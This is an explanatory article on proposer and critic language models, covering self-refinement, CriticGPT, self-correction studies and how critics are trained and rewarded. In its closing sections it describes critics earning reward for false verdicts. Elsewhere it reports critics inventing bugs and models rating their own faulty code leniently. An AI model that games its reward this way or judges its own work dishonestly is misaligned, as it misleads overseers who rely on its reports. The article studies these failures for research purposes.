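# Proposer and critic models: training with critique, and building the critic into a single model

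## What is a proposer and critic pair, and what is it used for?

In a proposer and critic pair, one language model, the proposer, answers a question or carries out a task, and another, the critic, describes in ordinary language what is wrong with the result. Most arrangements also have a judge (a person, model or automatic test) that gives the deciding verdict on the answer. Developers use these pairs to improve a finished model's answers and to train new models.

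Suppose a user asks for a Python function that averages a list of numbers. The proposer writes:

```python
def average(numbers):
    return sum(numbers) / len(numbers)
```

The critic points out that an empty list has length zero, so the function divides by zero and the program crashes. The proposer reads this comment and writes a revision:

```python
def average(numbers):
    if len(numbers) == 0:
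        return None
    return sum(numbers) / len(numbers)
```

For an empty list, the new version returns None, Python's marker for "no value". A judge can compare the two versions by running each on an empty list. Returning 0 would also have stopped the crash, but 0 can be a real average, so the rest of the program could not distinguish missing data from numbers that average to 0. A revision can therefore fix the problem the critic raised and still be poor, which is one reason to keep the judge's verdict separate from the critic's comment.

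Some papers call the proposer the generator, actor, solver or prover, and a verifier is usually a critic whose text ends in a verdict or a score. One model can fill several roles. In *Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023), a single model writes an answer, criticises it and rewrites it, with a different prompt for each step. *Critique-RL* (Xi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) instead trains a separate critic to work with a fixed actor. The critic can also be weaker than the proposer. In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026), a weak model comments on a stronger model's answer, and the stronger model then refines it.

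Xi and colleagues also separate two abilities a good critic needs. Discrimination is telling correct answers from incorrect ones. Helpfulness is how much the critique improves the proposer's revision. A critic that correctly comments "this function is wrong" has discriminated well but given the proposer almost nothing to work with. The comment "an empty list makes it divide by zero" also identifies the bug to fix.

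The idea came out of AI safety research. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed training models to argue against each other before a human judge, though language models were then too weak to try this in open conversation. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022) trained language models to write critiques of summaries. At the end of that year, *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) had a model criticise and rewrite its own harmful answers to make training data. Madaan and colleagues (2023) introduced a version that needed only prompts and no training.

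### Four uses of a critique

In the averaging example, the critique guides a revision. Madaan and colleagues repeat that step. In each round, the model receives the request with its earlier drafts and comments, writes a new draft, and comments on it, until a stopping rule applies or four rounds have passed. Their prompts ask for comments that name a particular passage and propose a concrete change. On a task of making programs run faster, OpenAI's ChatGPT succeeded on 23.9% of programs at the first attempt. Rewriting with no comment raised that to 24.8%, generic advice to 26.0%, and specific comments to 27.5%. The differences on this task are small, but success rose as the comments became more specific. The procedure doesn't change the model's weights, so a new request for an averaging function may well produce the same bug.

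The same comment can go to a judge instead. A reviewer with fifty functions to approve may never think to test the empty list, and the critique supplies that test case. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained critics at OpenAI to help people assess code that models had written. They also report that critics sometimes invent bugs. If the critic claimed that the averaging function fails on negative numbers, a hurried reviewer might reject a function that handles them correctly. A critic that informs a judge can help when a model is being used, where the verdict decides only whether to accept this piece of code, or when a model is being trained, where a developer collects many such verdicts and trains on them.

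Critiques can also supply a training reward. In reinforcement learning, a model produces answers, a procedure scores them, and training adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. The score is the reward, and the model needs no correct answer to copy. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a verifier for *DeepSeekMath-V2*, a system that writes mathematical proofs. The verifier lists the faults in a proof, then scores it 1 if it is complete and rigorous, 0.5 if the logic is sound but details are wrong or missing, and 0 if it is fatally flawed. That score became the proposer's reward. On a similar scale, the first averaging function might earn 0.5. The proposer's training would use only that number, not the words "empty list", so the proposer would have to discover by trial which change raises the score. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (Tayal, Sharma and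 colleagues, 2026), a survey of feedback in natural language, describes training methods as a range from those that keep the whole critique to those that compress it into one number.

Many of the experiments in this field use a reinforcement learning method called Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024), an earlier project than the proof system above, introduced. For each question the model samples a group of answers, and GRPO scores each answer against the rest of its group:

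advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

Suppose the proposer writes four averaging functions, and only one handles an empty list. That one gets a reward of 1 and the others get 0. The group average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so the correct function has an advantage of about +1.73 and each of the others about −0.58. Training makes the correct function more probable and the faulty ones less probable, while a clipping rule limits how much a single update changes the model. If all four fail, every advantage is zero, so the group provides no signal about what to change.

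The remaining use is to produce training data for the proposer. Supervised fine-tuning trains a model on example pairs of request and answer, which makes it more likely to give similar answers. Here the developer would pair the original request with the corrected function and leave out the faulty draft and the critique. Bai and colleagues did this with harmful requests. In one example, a user asks for help breaking into a neighbour's wifi, and the model's first reply recommends an app. When prompted to criticise that reply, the model writes that this would invade the neighbour's privacy and might be illegal, and it then writes a revision that advises against the plan. The researchers repeated the criticism and revision using a short list of written principles, which they called a constitution, and fine-tuned a model on the final revisions. A later stage of the project used reinforcement learning,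 with a reward derived from a model's choices between pairs of answers.

This kind of training is a form of distillation, in which a model learns to reproduce the outputs of another model, or its own outputs from when it had more help or more time. According to a survey by Tayal and colleagues, early work trained on the refined answer alone, and later work kept the critique in the input so that the model would learn how a correction follows from a critique. They warn that a model trained with the critique may learn to obey any critique, including a wrong one.

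In practice, these uses differ mainly in how long the effect of the criticism lasts. Tayal and colleagues give the example of a coding agent, a model that edits and runs software. While working on a problem, it writes a patch, runs the tests, criticises the result and revises, none of which changes the model. If a developer later fine-tunes the model on the successful and failed attempts, the same feedback affects every future task. A critic used only in training can be absent afterwards. Irving and colleagues planned their debate game so that, once the debaters are trained, the opening answer is enough and the argument can be skipped.

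### Why checking can be easier than answering

A simpler way to use a critic is best-of-n, in which the model samples n answers, the critic scores them all, and the highest-scoring answer is kept. Given eight versions of the averaging function, the developer keeps one in which the critic found no fault. The weights do not change, but this is still optimisation, because it selects for whatever the critic scores highly. Shao and colleagues ran 32 separate attempts at each problem in a set of olympiad proofs and kept the proof the model itself scored highest. Their verifier graded the chosen proofs clearly higher than the average attempt.

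Selection of this sort only pays if the model checks answers better than it produces them. The amount by which it does so is the generation-verification gap. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, turned the notion into something measurable. Let f be the model that generates answers, g the model that checks them, and J the average quality of a set of answers. Then

gap(f, g) = J(answers from f after filtering or reweighting by g's scores) − J(answers from f)

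Suppose 40 of 100 sampled functions are correct, and the checker keeps 50, of which 35 are correct. Accuracy rises from 40% to 70%, so the gap is 30 points. The gap is about zero if the checker keeps functions at random, and negative if it tends to keep faulty functions at a higher rate than correct ones. A generator that is already 99% accurate can gain at most one point, so Song and colleagues also define a relative gap, which divides the gain on each question by the improvement still possible on that question. For the 100 functions, the relative gap is 30 points out of a possible 60, or one half.

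The gap is not always positive. In experiments by Song and colleagues, some small models, including the 7-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 2, answered a fair number of mathematics questions correctly but, with nearly every checking method, gained nothing from filtering their answers by their own scores. The gap also measures only discrimination. A checker can sort good functions from bad ones without being able to describe the problem with the empty list, and a proposer needs that description to revise its function.

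The gap matters most where answers are hard to judge. Anyone can test the averaging function by running it, but a long proof has no final number to compare with an answer key. Even where there is such a number, Shao and colleagues observe, a model can reach it through faulty reasoning. They found that models trained only on final answers often declared invalid proofs valid. They argued that the lack of a gap was holding back further progress on proofs, and they set out to create one by training the verifier. The same concern motivates research on scalable oversight, which seeks ways for weaker supervisors to reliably supervise systems more capable than they are. A critique can help a weak judge assess an answer because, as Saunders and colleagues put it, confirming a bug is easier than finding one. Once someone has thought of giving the averaging function an empty list, anyone can confirm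 the fault by running one line.

That advantage is greater when the critic finds a fault. A specific fault, once named, is often easy to confirm, but an answer may have faults if the critic finds none. The judge still has to decide how much weight to give a failed search for errors, which depends on how good the critic is at searching.

### Critics that write nothing

Reinforcement learning used the word "critic" long before language models wrote reviews. In actor-critic methods, the actor chooses actions and the critic predicts the reward to come. This critic outputs only a number, and doesn't identify errors or suggest fixes. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a widely used method for training language models, has this type of critic. *Start Classifying* (2026) describes a simplified case in which the learning signal for an answer is the outcome, 1 for success and 0 for failure, minus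 a baseline, the critic's predicted chance of success. If the critic predicts 0.7, a correct answer yields +0.3 and a wrong one −0.7.

GRPO drops this estimator and uses the group average as its baseline. This is a considerable saving, since the estimator is typically as large as the model being trained, as the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) notes. The two meanings of "critic" can be confused. The proof system of Shao and colleagues is built around a critic that writes out faults, but it uses GRPO and so trains without a critic in the numerical sense. *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic* (2026) is about numerical value estimates drawn from a model's internal states, although its title suggests written self-criticism.

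Another relative of the critic is the discriminator in a generative adversarial network, best known for producing images. The discriminator receives a sample and outputs the probability that it came from real data rather than from the generator, which is trained to produce samples that the discriminator mistakes for real ones. This output doesn't measure whether the sample is correct, and it includes no reasons. An averaging function that fails on an empty list could easily pass such a test, because human programmers often make the same mistake.

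### Two meanings of internalising critique

Running a separate critic takes time and computation, and several research groups have tried to build the critic's contribution into the proposer. These groups describe two different results in similar language.

One is a single model that writes its own critique before it finishes. If asked for the averaging function, it would write the short version, note that an empty list breaks it, and give the corrected code, all in one response. Shao and colleagues trained their proof writer to follow each proof with a written analysis in the verifier's format. *Stepwise Think-Critique* describes a model that alternates between reasoning and self-critique at every step. Such models still do the critic's job, in text that people can inspect.

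The other result is a model that answers better without a written critique, so it produces the version with the empty-list check on its first attempt. *ICRL* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) observes that a model may correct an error when given a critique, then fail on the same question without it. The successful answer y comes from π(y | q, c), the model's distribution over answers given the question q and the critique c, but the aim is to improve π(y | q), its distribution given the question alone. Simply rewarding the successful answers can teach the model to do well when a critique is present, which is a different skill. The fine-tuning in *Constitutional AI* pursued the same aim by pairing the original request with the revised answer.

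The two results need different tests. To test written self-critique, one can check whether the faults the model names exist and whether they justify its verdict, a step called meta-verification. Improvement without a critique leaves no such text to check, so one has to compare the model's unaided answers before and after training. Even then it can be unclear what the model has learned. *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that models sometimes recover from errors the researchers inserted into their reasoning, and reach the right answer without ever mentioning the error. A model that writes a correct averaging function on the first attempt may therefore have avoided the mistake entirely, or have made it and corrected it without writing that down.

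## Can a model find the faults in its own work?

Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI argued in 2022 that a model can find faults in its own work because recognising an error is easier than avoiding one. They were answering an objection they had raised themselves, that a model able to recognise a mistake should be able to avoid making it. Their experiments on short summaries largely supported their answer. Later tests on mathematics and code were often less favourable, and the results depended heavily on how researchers presented the work to the model and on who decided when to revise it.

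### Critiques of summaries

Saunders and colleagues used topic-based summarisation, in which the model reads a passage and summarises one aspect of it, such as a story's setting. They collected over 6,000 such questions on more than 2,000 short stories, Wikipedia articles and web pages. One passage describes a quiet king who takes the narrator adventuring, and its last words reveal that he is Steve from the video game Minecraft. A summary that mentions only a medieval kingdom is therefore incomplete.

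Hired labellers wrote examples of six skills, and the team fine-tuned a single model on all of them. The model learned to write a summary, judge whether a summary has a flaw, and write a critique, such as "The answer should mention that the setting is a video game." It also learned to judge whether a critique is valid and helpful, and to revise a summary with or without a critique. Because one model did all six tasks, the critic had no knowledge that the proposer lacked.

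The team tested whether the critiques helped people by asking labellers to list every fault they could find in a summary. Labellers who also saw up to eight critiques from the model found about 50% more faults. On summaries that the model had written, the critiques raised the share in which labellers found a fault from 54% to 78% and lowered the average rating from 5.6 to 4.9 out of 7.

To check whether the longer list of faults came from people accepting bad suggestions, the team had labellers write summaries with a subtle, deliberate flaw and measured how often other labellers reported it. Labellers reported the flaw 27% of the time without help and 45% of the time with it. The people who had planted the flaws judged 71% of the assisted critiques valid, against 73% of the unassisted ones, so the extra faults were mostly real. However, the largest increase was in minor faults.

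The team repeated the measurements on five models of different capability. Under 15% of the weakest models' summaries had no faults that labellers could find, compared with over 30% of the best models', so the stronger models had less to criticise and their faults were harder to spot. Even so, the stronger models wrote helpful critiques of their own summaries more often than the weaker ones did. The trend was less consistent on four artificial tasks, such as adding six-digit numbers, and the researchers saw no strong reason to treat it as a general law. Even the best model wrote helpful critiques much less often than people did.

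Larger models improved their summaries by using critiques to revise them, while small models gained little or nothing. But revising with a critique beat revising without one only when the model sampled several critiques and used the one it scored as most helpful. Sampling several revisions without critiques and keeping the best seemed a better use of the same computation.

### Faults that a model detects but doesn't describe

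A model that correctly scores the Minecraft summary as flawed may still fail to write a valid critique of it, and a person who relied on its critiques would then miss the fault. To measure how often this happens, Saunders and colleagues compared three quantities:

- G, for generator: the average quality of one sampled answer.
- D, for discriminator: the average quality when the model samples two answers and keeps the one that its own yes-or-no score rates less likely to be flawed.
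- C, for critique: the average quality when the model samples two answers and criticises both, and a person keeps the one with the less severe valid criticism.

The differences between them are the generator-discriminator-critique gaps:

GD gap = D − G  
GC gap = C − G  
CD gap = D − C

Suppose 40% of a model's summaries are flawless, so G is 40%. A perfect selector choosing between two summaries would get a flawless one whenever either was flawless, which happens 1 − 0.6² = 64% of the time. If choosing by the model's own score gets a flawless summary 58% of the time, and choosing with the help of its critiques does so 50% of the time, the GD gap is 18 points, the GC gap is 10 and the CD gap is 8. The GD gap is a form of the generation-verification gap in which the filter is a choice between two answers. The CD gap is the part of the model's ability to sort answers that its written critiques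 don't convey to the reader.

In the experiments, the GD and GC gaps were positive except where a model could not do the task at all. The CD gap was positive for summaries and a logic puzzle, but negative for addition and reading comprehension, where choosing by critique worked better than choosing by score. For summaries, the CD gap stayed about the same as models grew, so their ability to describe faults did not catch up with their ability to detect them.

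A positive CD gap doesn't prove that the model has identified a specific fault and left it out of its critique. The researchers point out that the score could reflect something like writing style, if the model had learned that certain labellers tend to write flawed summaries, and then it would have no specific fault to describe. The score can also miss faults that a critique finds. McAleese and colleagues trained classifiers to predict whether someone had inserted a bug into code. In the 10% of cases where the largest classifier was most confidently wrong, their critic still identified the bug about 54% of the time. They tentatively concluded that a classifier is a poor way to measure everything the model can detect.

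Reasoning models, which write out a long chain of working before they answer, can reach the right answer without correcting an error in that working. How often they correct errors in writing varies widely between models. In *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, researchers inserted errors into the models' working on school mathematics problems. Models in the DeepSeek-R1 family reached the right answer in 55% to 78% of cases while leaving the error uncorrected in the text, and openly corrected it in fewer than 6%. Qwen3-4B, a small model from another family, openly recovered from 42.7% of the errors on the same problems and from 81.9% on a harder set.

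### CriticGPT and invented bugs

In 2024 McAleese and colleagues moved from summaries to real programming requests from ChatGPT's training data. They trained their critic, CriticGPT, a model from the GPT-4 family, by reinforcement learning on people's ratings of critiques. They paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written and to explain each one, so that the faults would have known descriptions. They also tested the critic on natural bugs, which ChatGPT had produced and a person had already caught. The inserted bugs were more severe and harder to find, but less typical of the errors that models make.

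One request was for a function that opens files only inside a folder called "/safedir". ChatGPT's code checked whether the file's path began with those characters, which would also allow access to a folder called "/safedir_old". CriticGPT pointed out the loophole and suggested a safer check. It also criticized the code for opening files only for reading, although the request required nothing more.

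Contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human reviewers' more than 80% of the time on inserted bugs and 63% of the time on natural bugs. The human reviewers had a median of five years' experience with Python, spent around fifty minutes on each critique, and could run the code. But the researchers describe them as representative of the people who check ChatGPT's training data, not as the best reviewers available.

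CriticGPT also invented more bugs than people did, and raised more trivial complaints. A critique with more claims is more likely to include the real bug, and also more likely to include a false one. The researchers made this trade-off adjustable by sampling many critiques of the same code and keeping the one with the highest value of

predicted human rating + k × number of passages criticised

A higher k favours longer critiques, which catch more real bugs but also report more that don't exist. The researchers did not know which k would produce the best training data, because finding out would have required a separate, expensive training run for each value.

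People working with CriticGPT wrote more complete critiques than people working alone, and invented fewer problems than CriticGPT did by itself. They usually started from its comments, deleted some and rarely added any. Their critiques were no more complete than CriticGPT's own, so people helped mainly by removing false claims.

The critic could also find faults that an earlier check had missed. The team ran it on ChatGPT answers that a labeller had rated flawless, most of which did not involve code. When the critic reported a problem, a second person agreed in 24% of cases that the answer deserved a substantially lower rating. Without a critique, second reviewers lowered the rating that much in 6% of cases. The comparison is imperfect because the 24% covers only answers the critic had flagged, but it suggests that the flags were informative.

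Results on competition programming were mostly negative. Contractors had twenty minutes to decide which of two solutions was correct, without running either, and the critiques did not significantly help them. The researchers had sampled many solutions to find ones that were hard to recognise as wrong, but gave the critic only one attempt at each. They suspected this imbalance was why the critiques didn't help.

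Both OpenAI studies used models that developers replaced long ago, so we can infer little about current critics from their success rates. In both, the critic received the answer as text to review, and people decided which of the critic's claims to accept. Later experiments changed these conditions and found that a model can do much worse when it judges its own work and acts on that judgement without a person's review.

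### Self-correction without outside help

In Self-Refine (2023), a model revises its answer using its own comments. In Reflexion (2023), it writes a reflection on a failed attempt before trying again. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) examined such methods on reasoning problems in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*. They focused on intrinsic self-correction, in which the model revises an answer using only its own abilities. Their models answered a question, reviewed the answer and answered again, for at most two rounds.

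Several earlier studies had reported gains from this kind of procedure, but they used an oracle, meaning that the researchers checked each attempt against an answer key and stopped once the answer was correct. Huang and colleagues ran the same models with and without the oracle on school mathematics problems (GSM8K) and multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge (CommonSenseQA). The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

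| Model and test | First answer | Revision stops when correct | Two rounds, no answer key |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9 | 84.3 | 74.7 |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8 | 89.7 | 41.8 |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5 | 97.5 | 89.0 |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0 | 85.5 | 80.0 |

Every score rose with the answer key and fell without it. The stopping rule keeps the model from revising correct answers, so its score can't fall. On a multiple-choice test, even blind guessing would look like self-correction under this rule. Suppose a model gets 76 of 100 five-option questions right. If it guesses again on the 24 it missed, choosing among the four remaining options, it will get 6 right on average. Another guess on the remaining 18, with three options left, will add 6 more on average. The score rises from 76% to 88% without any criticism, close to GPT-3.5's 89.7%.

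Without the rule, a model can also replace correct answers with wrong ones. Let a be the accuracy of the first answers, f the fraction of wrong answers that revision fixes, and b the fraction of correct answers that it breaks. Then

accuracy after revision = a(1 − b) + (1 − a)f

Revision raises a model's accuracy only if f/b is greater than a/(1 − a), where a is its accuracy before revision, f is the fraction of wrong answers it fixes, and b is the fraction of correct answers it breaks. At 50% accuracy, f only has to be greater than b. At 95%, f has to be more than 19 times b, because the model has 19 times as many correct answers to break as wrong ones to fix. Oracle stopping sets b to zero by ending revision once the answer is correct.

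GPT-3.5 kept its first answer to about three quarters of the mathematics problems. When it changed an answer, it went from right to wrong more often than from wrong to right. Huang and colleagues suggest that many wrong options on the multiple-choice questions look somewhat relevant, and that a request to review the answer may push the model towards one of them. They tried several wordings of the request, including one stating that the answer might be correct or incorrect, but accuracy still fell.

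Huang and colleagues found two other ways in which earlier comparisons had favoured self-correction. One was giving clearer instructions in the feedback prompt than in the first prompt. In one Self-Refine task, the model had to write sentences using all of 20 to 30 given concepts, but only the feedback prompt clearly said to use them all. When Huang and colleagues reran that setup, self-correction raised the share of concepts used from 53.0% to 61.1%. When they put the full instruction in the first prompt, the model used 81.8% of the concepts on its first attempt, and self-correction lowered that to 75.1%.

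The other problem was that criticism uses computation that could go towards generating more answers. In multi-agent debate, several copies of a model read and criticise one another's answers. On GSM8K, debate did better than a single answer, but a debate that used nine responses reached 83.0%, while a majority vote over nine independent responses reached 88.2%.

These results apply to reasoning problems and models from 2023. Huang and colleagues expected self-correction to work better for style and safety, where models can judge their own replies more accurately. For reasoning, a stronger model may not be better at correcting itself. In *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026), GPT-3.5 and a Claude model corrected their own errors at 1.6 to 1.7 times the rate of a stronger DeepSeek model. The paper suggests that stronger models make fewer shallow mistakes, so their remaining errors are harder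 to fix. If so, f falls as a rises, and both changes make it harder for revision to raise accuracy.

### The same error from someone else

A model may leave its own error uncorrected because it can't recognise the error or because it isn't checking. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) separates these explanations by placing the same error in either the model's own reply or the user's message. In one example, which asks what 1 + 1 equals, the model stops after "The answer is 3" if the researcher inserts that sentence at the start of its reply, but corrects it to 2 if the sentence is in the user's message.

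Tsui calls the difference the self-correction blind spot:

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's reply / accuracy with the error in the user's message)

The blind spot is 0% if the model recovers equally well in both cases and 100% if it never recovers from an error in its own reply. It averaged 64.5% across 14 openly available models without reasoning training. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3%, so the models could have corrected most of the errors they missed.

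The likely cause is that the example answers models are usually trained on contain almost no mistakes that are then corrected, while the written working of reasoning models contains many. Tsui fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 5,306 examples of such working, and its blind spot shrank by 76.0%. The improvement appeared on mathematics problems even though nearly all of the examples were about other subjects, so the model had probably learned a habit of checking rather than new facts.

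Reasoning models had little or no blind spot for errors planted in their own solutions. A 70-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning corrected 91.6% of such errors in school mathematics problems, and 88.9% of the same errors when they appeared in a user's message.

But the models had not made these errors themselves. Tsui also collected mistakes that models had made naturally and left uncorrected, and presented them as a user's. The models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. A natural mistake often reflects something the model doesn't know or can't work out, and attributing the mistake to someone else doesn't change that. The 64.5% figure is therefore a poor estimate of how many errors developers could eliminate by having a model treat its work as someone else's.

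In *The Self-Correction Illusion*, Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) looked more closely at how the apparent source of a claim affects whether a model rejects it. They inserted a false claim, such as 5 × 16 = 96, into a model's working and asked it to check its reasoning. They then repeated the claim, word for word, labelled as a user's message, a calculator's output or an entry in the model's stored memory. In 10 of 12 combinations of model and task, at least one of these labels significantly increased how often the model explicitly rejected the claim, by 23 to 93 percentage points. Repeating the claim inside the model's own working had little effect, and general warnings that earlier steps might contain errors were far less effective than the best label.

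Final answers did not improve significantly, because the models had often reached the right answer anyway without mentioning the false claim. The relabelling mainly helped them describe the error, which is useful to a judge reading the critique but may not help the proposer. The two reasoning models in the main comparison corrected errors more often to begin with and generally gained less. Each combination had only 30 problems, so the individual figures are rough.

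Reasoning training doesn't remove every form of leniency. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) had ten models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, rate code and actions either in the conversation where they had produced them or in a new one. On programming problems, when the models rated code in a new conversation, a randomly chosen working program got a higher rating than a randomly chosen faulty one about 99% of the time. This fell to 89% when the model rated its code in the same reply that produced it, and to 92% when it did so in its next reply. The models had mainly become more generous towards faulty code.

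More reasoning did not consistently reduce the bias. Telling a model "you wrote this" in a new conversation barely changed its ratings. The bias was strongest when a model rated work it had just produced, and much weaker when researchers replaced that work with another model's code. This may explain why reasoning models do so well at finding planted errors but can still judge their own errors poorly. As a simple precaution, developers can copy the work into a new conversation before asking for a critique.

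### When self-criticism carries information

A new conversation removes some bias but adds no information about the answer. If the model instead runs its averaging function on an empty list, the error message shows that the function is wrong and where it failed. Huang and colleagues list code execution, search engines and calculators among the kinds of feedback that had improved corrections in other studies. In *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026), models wrote their reasoning in separate steps, looked for the first wrong one and started again from the step before it. This gave gains of 20% to 40% over ordinary step-by-step reasoning, but an oracle verified the answers. The models could find the faulty step more reliably than they could decide whether there was one.

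For revision to help without an outside check, the model must be better at judging answers than at producing them, by enough to make up for the correct answers it spoils. Whether it is depends on the task. A model can often recognise that a reply it wrote is rude or dangerous, which is why the revisions in *Constitutional AI* could work without an answer key. But if a model has misunderstood a mathematics problem, it is likely to repeat the misunderstanding when it reviews its answer. A developer can estimate f and b on a set of questions with known answers before deciding whether to let the model revise the rest.

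Training can also widen the gap. McAleese and colleagues estimated that, without training on critiques, ChatGPT would have needed around 30 times as much initial training computation to match CriticGPT at finding inserted bugs. Tsui's examples took far fewer resources to produce, but they taught a model to use knowledge it already had. For harder work, a model has to learn both to check its work habitually and to tell which objections are correct. Shao and colleagues' proof writer, for instance, tended to overrate its own proofs even when a separately trained verifier could find the faults.

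## How is a critic trained to give useful criticism?

OpenAI trained CriticGPT on people's ratings of critiques. These ratings are expensive, and their quality is limited by how well the raters understand the work. Several later methods calculate the critic's reward automatically from something easier to check than the critique. The reward can depend on whether the critic's verdict is right, whether the proposer's revision succeeds, or whether an outside test confirms the fault the critic reported. The choice of reward matters because a critic often lacks qualities that its reward doesn't measure.

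The formulas in this section use x for the question, y for the proposer's first answer, c for the critique and y′ for the revision. R(y) is 1 if y is correct and 0 if it isn't.

### Rewarding a correct verdict

The simplest reward ignores the critic's advice:

r_verdict = 1 if the critic's verdict on y agrees with R(y), otherwise 0

This method compares the critic's verdict on the first answer with an answer key, and it doesn't need a revised answer. When the averaging function crashes on an empty list, a critic that calls the function wrong earns a reward of 1, whether it mentions the empty list or only complains about the variable names.

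Xi and colleagues tested r_verdict by itself. Their critic was a 3-billion-parameter model from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family. After learning from example critiques, it gave the right verdict on 66.5% of answers to MATH, a set of competition math problems. Training on r_verdict raised that to 78.7%, but the proposer's accuracy after revision rose only from 44.2% to 45.9%. In one of their examples, the critic correctly detects an error but gives such poor advice that the revision is also wrong.

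A verdict is enough for some purposes. A reward model, which scores answers so that another model can train on the scores, usually outputs only a number. CLoud and Critic-RM, two reward models from 2024, write a critique before they give the score. *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes these critiques as mainly a by-product of the score, not as advice for a revision. Generative verifiers also write out reasons or counterevidence before they score or select an answer. Reward models usually get their ground truth from stored human preferences or ratings. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) object in *RLAC* that such evaluators stay fixed while the proposer keeps changing.

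### Rewarding a successful revision

To train a critic to give good advice, a developer can let the proposer act on the advice and check the result:

r_revision = R(y′)

*RL4F* (2023) did this with GPT-3 as the proposer. It trained a separate critic on the final task score and left GPT-3 unchanged. Xie and colleagues developed the idea for programming in a method called CTRL, where R(y′) is 1 if the revised program passes every unit test. Training maximises the average of R(y′) when

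c is sampled from Q(c | x, y), the critic  
y′ is sampled from π(y′ | x, y, c), the proposer

Only the critic's weights change. Unit tests provide the ground truth during training, but the trained critic receives only the problem and the program.

Both models were 32-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5-Coder. Each critique contained an analysis, suggestions and a verdict of "correct" or "incorrect". The prompt told the critic not to give the solution, because it could otherwise earn the reward by solving the problem itself.

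Few critiques of a difficult program lead to a successful revision, so reinforcement learning has little to reward at first. The researchers therefore first ran each program and gave the critic a hint based on the outcome, such as the input, expected output and actual output. They fine-tuned the critic on the resulting critiques with the hints removed. They then trained it with GRPO, sampling eight critiques of the same program and comparing the revisions that followed. They had tried PPO, but its value estimator gave unstable predictions, probably because a critique's effect depends on the whole text and is hard to attribute to parts of it.

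The table shows results on CodeContests, a set of competitive programming problems. All figures are percentages of the whole set.

| Critic | Correct at the end | Wrong made right | Right made wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.88 | – | – |
| Untrained | 8.36 | 2.30 | 1.82 |
| Untrained, but shown the test results | 11.76 | 3.88 | 0.00 |
| Fine-tuned on example critiques | 8.36 | 3.52 | 3.03 |
| After reinforcement learning | 11.76 | 4.73 | 0.85 |
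| After reinforcement learning, five rounds | 16.24 | 9.21 | 0.85 |

Fine-tuning the critic helped the proposer fix more programs but also led it to break more, so the proposer ended up with no more working programs than it had with the untrained critic. Reinforcement learning greatly reduced how many programs the proposer broke. The trained critic did as well without test results as the untrained critic did with them.

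The gains were smaller on two easier sets of problems. One round of criticism raised accuracy from 30.5% to 33.2% on LiveCodeBench and from 77.8% to 78.8% on MBPP+. Revised programs on LiveCodeBench also ran out of time more often than first attempts (16.6% compared with 10.5%).

The trained critic also helped a stronger proposer, but not consistently. When GPT-4o wrote the programs, five rounds of the trained critic's criticism raised accuracy on CodeContests from 20.6% to 25.5%, while five rounds of GPT-4o's own criticism left it unchanged. On LiveCodeBench, however, GPT-4o reached 33.4% after one round with the trained critic, compared with 35.4% after one round with the untrained critic.

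Reinforcement learning barely changed the accuracy of the critic's verdicts. Xie and colleagues measured accuracy with an F1 score that gives equal weight to passing and failing programs. Fine-tuning, in which the hints revealed the correct verdict, raised the score from 61.2 to 68.6, and reinforcement learning on revisions then raised it to 69.1.

### How a false verdict earns the reward

Suppose the proposer writes the averaging function correctly, with a check for an empty list. The critic responds, "Incorrect. This fails on negative numbers." The proposer submits the same code again. It passes every test, so R(y′) is 1 and the critic receives the full reward for a false verdict.

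Xi and colleagues tested two other rewards that depend on the proposer's attempts. One is the change in correctness:

r_change = R(y′) − R(y)

The other, r_correction, is 1 if a wrong answer becomes right, 0.2 if a right answer stays right, and 0 if the revision is wrong. The table shows that neither solves the problem.

| First answer | Verdict | Revision | r_verdict | r_revision | r_change | r_correction |
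|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | "Correct" | Right | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Right | "Incorrect" | Right | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Right | "Incorrect" | Wrong | 0 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Wrong | "Incorrect" | Right | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Wrong | "Incorrect" | Wrong | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first two rows have opposite verdicts but the same three revision-based rewards. The last row shows the reverse problem, where a critic correctly identifies a wrong answer but gets no reward because the proposer can't fix it.

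Comparing critiques within a group can even make a false verdict more likely. For example, a group might contain four critiques of the correct averaging function, two calling it correct and two calling it incorrect. The proposer ignores one of the false critiques but follows the other and breaks the code. Under r_revision, the critique it followed gets a reward of 0 and the other three get 1. GRPO then gives the harmful critique an advantage of −1.73 and each of the others +0.58, so training reinforces the ignored false verdict as strongly as each of the true ones.

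Xi and colleagues saw related problems when they trained a 3-billion-parameter critic on GSM8K. With r_revision or r_change, the critic became too conservative, protecting correct answers but doing little to get wrong ones fixed. With r_correction, it became too aggressive, getting more wrong answers fixed but not protecting correct ones enough. Under each reward, the critic's verdicts improved on either correct or incorrect answers and got worse on the other.

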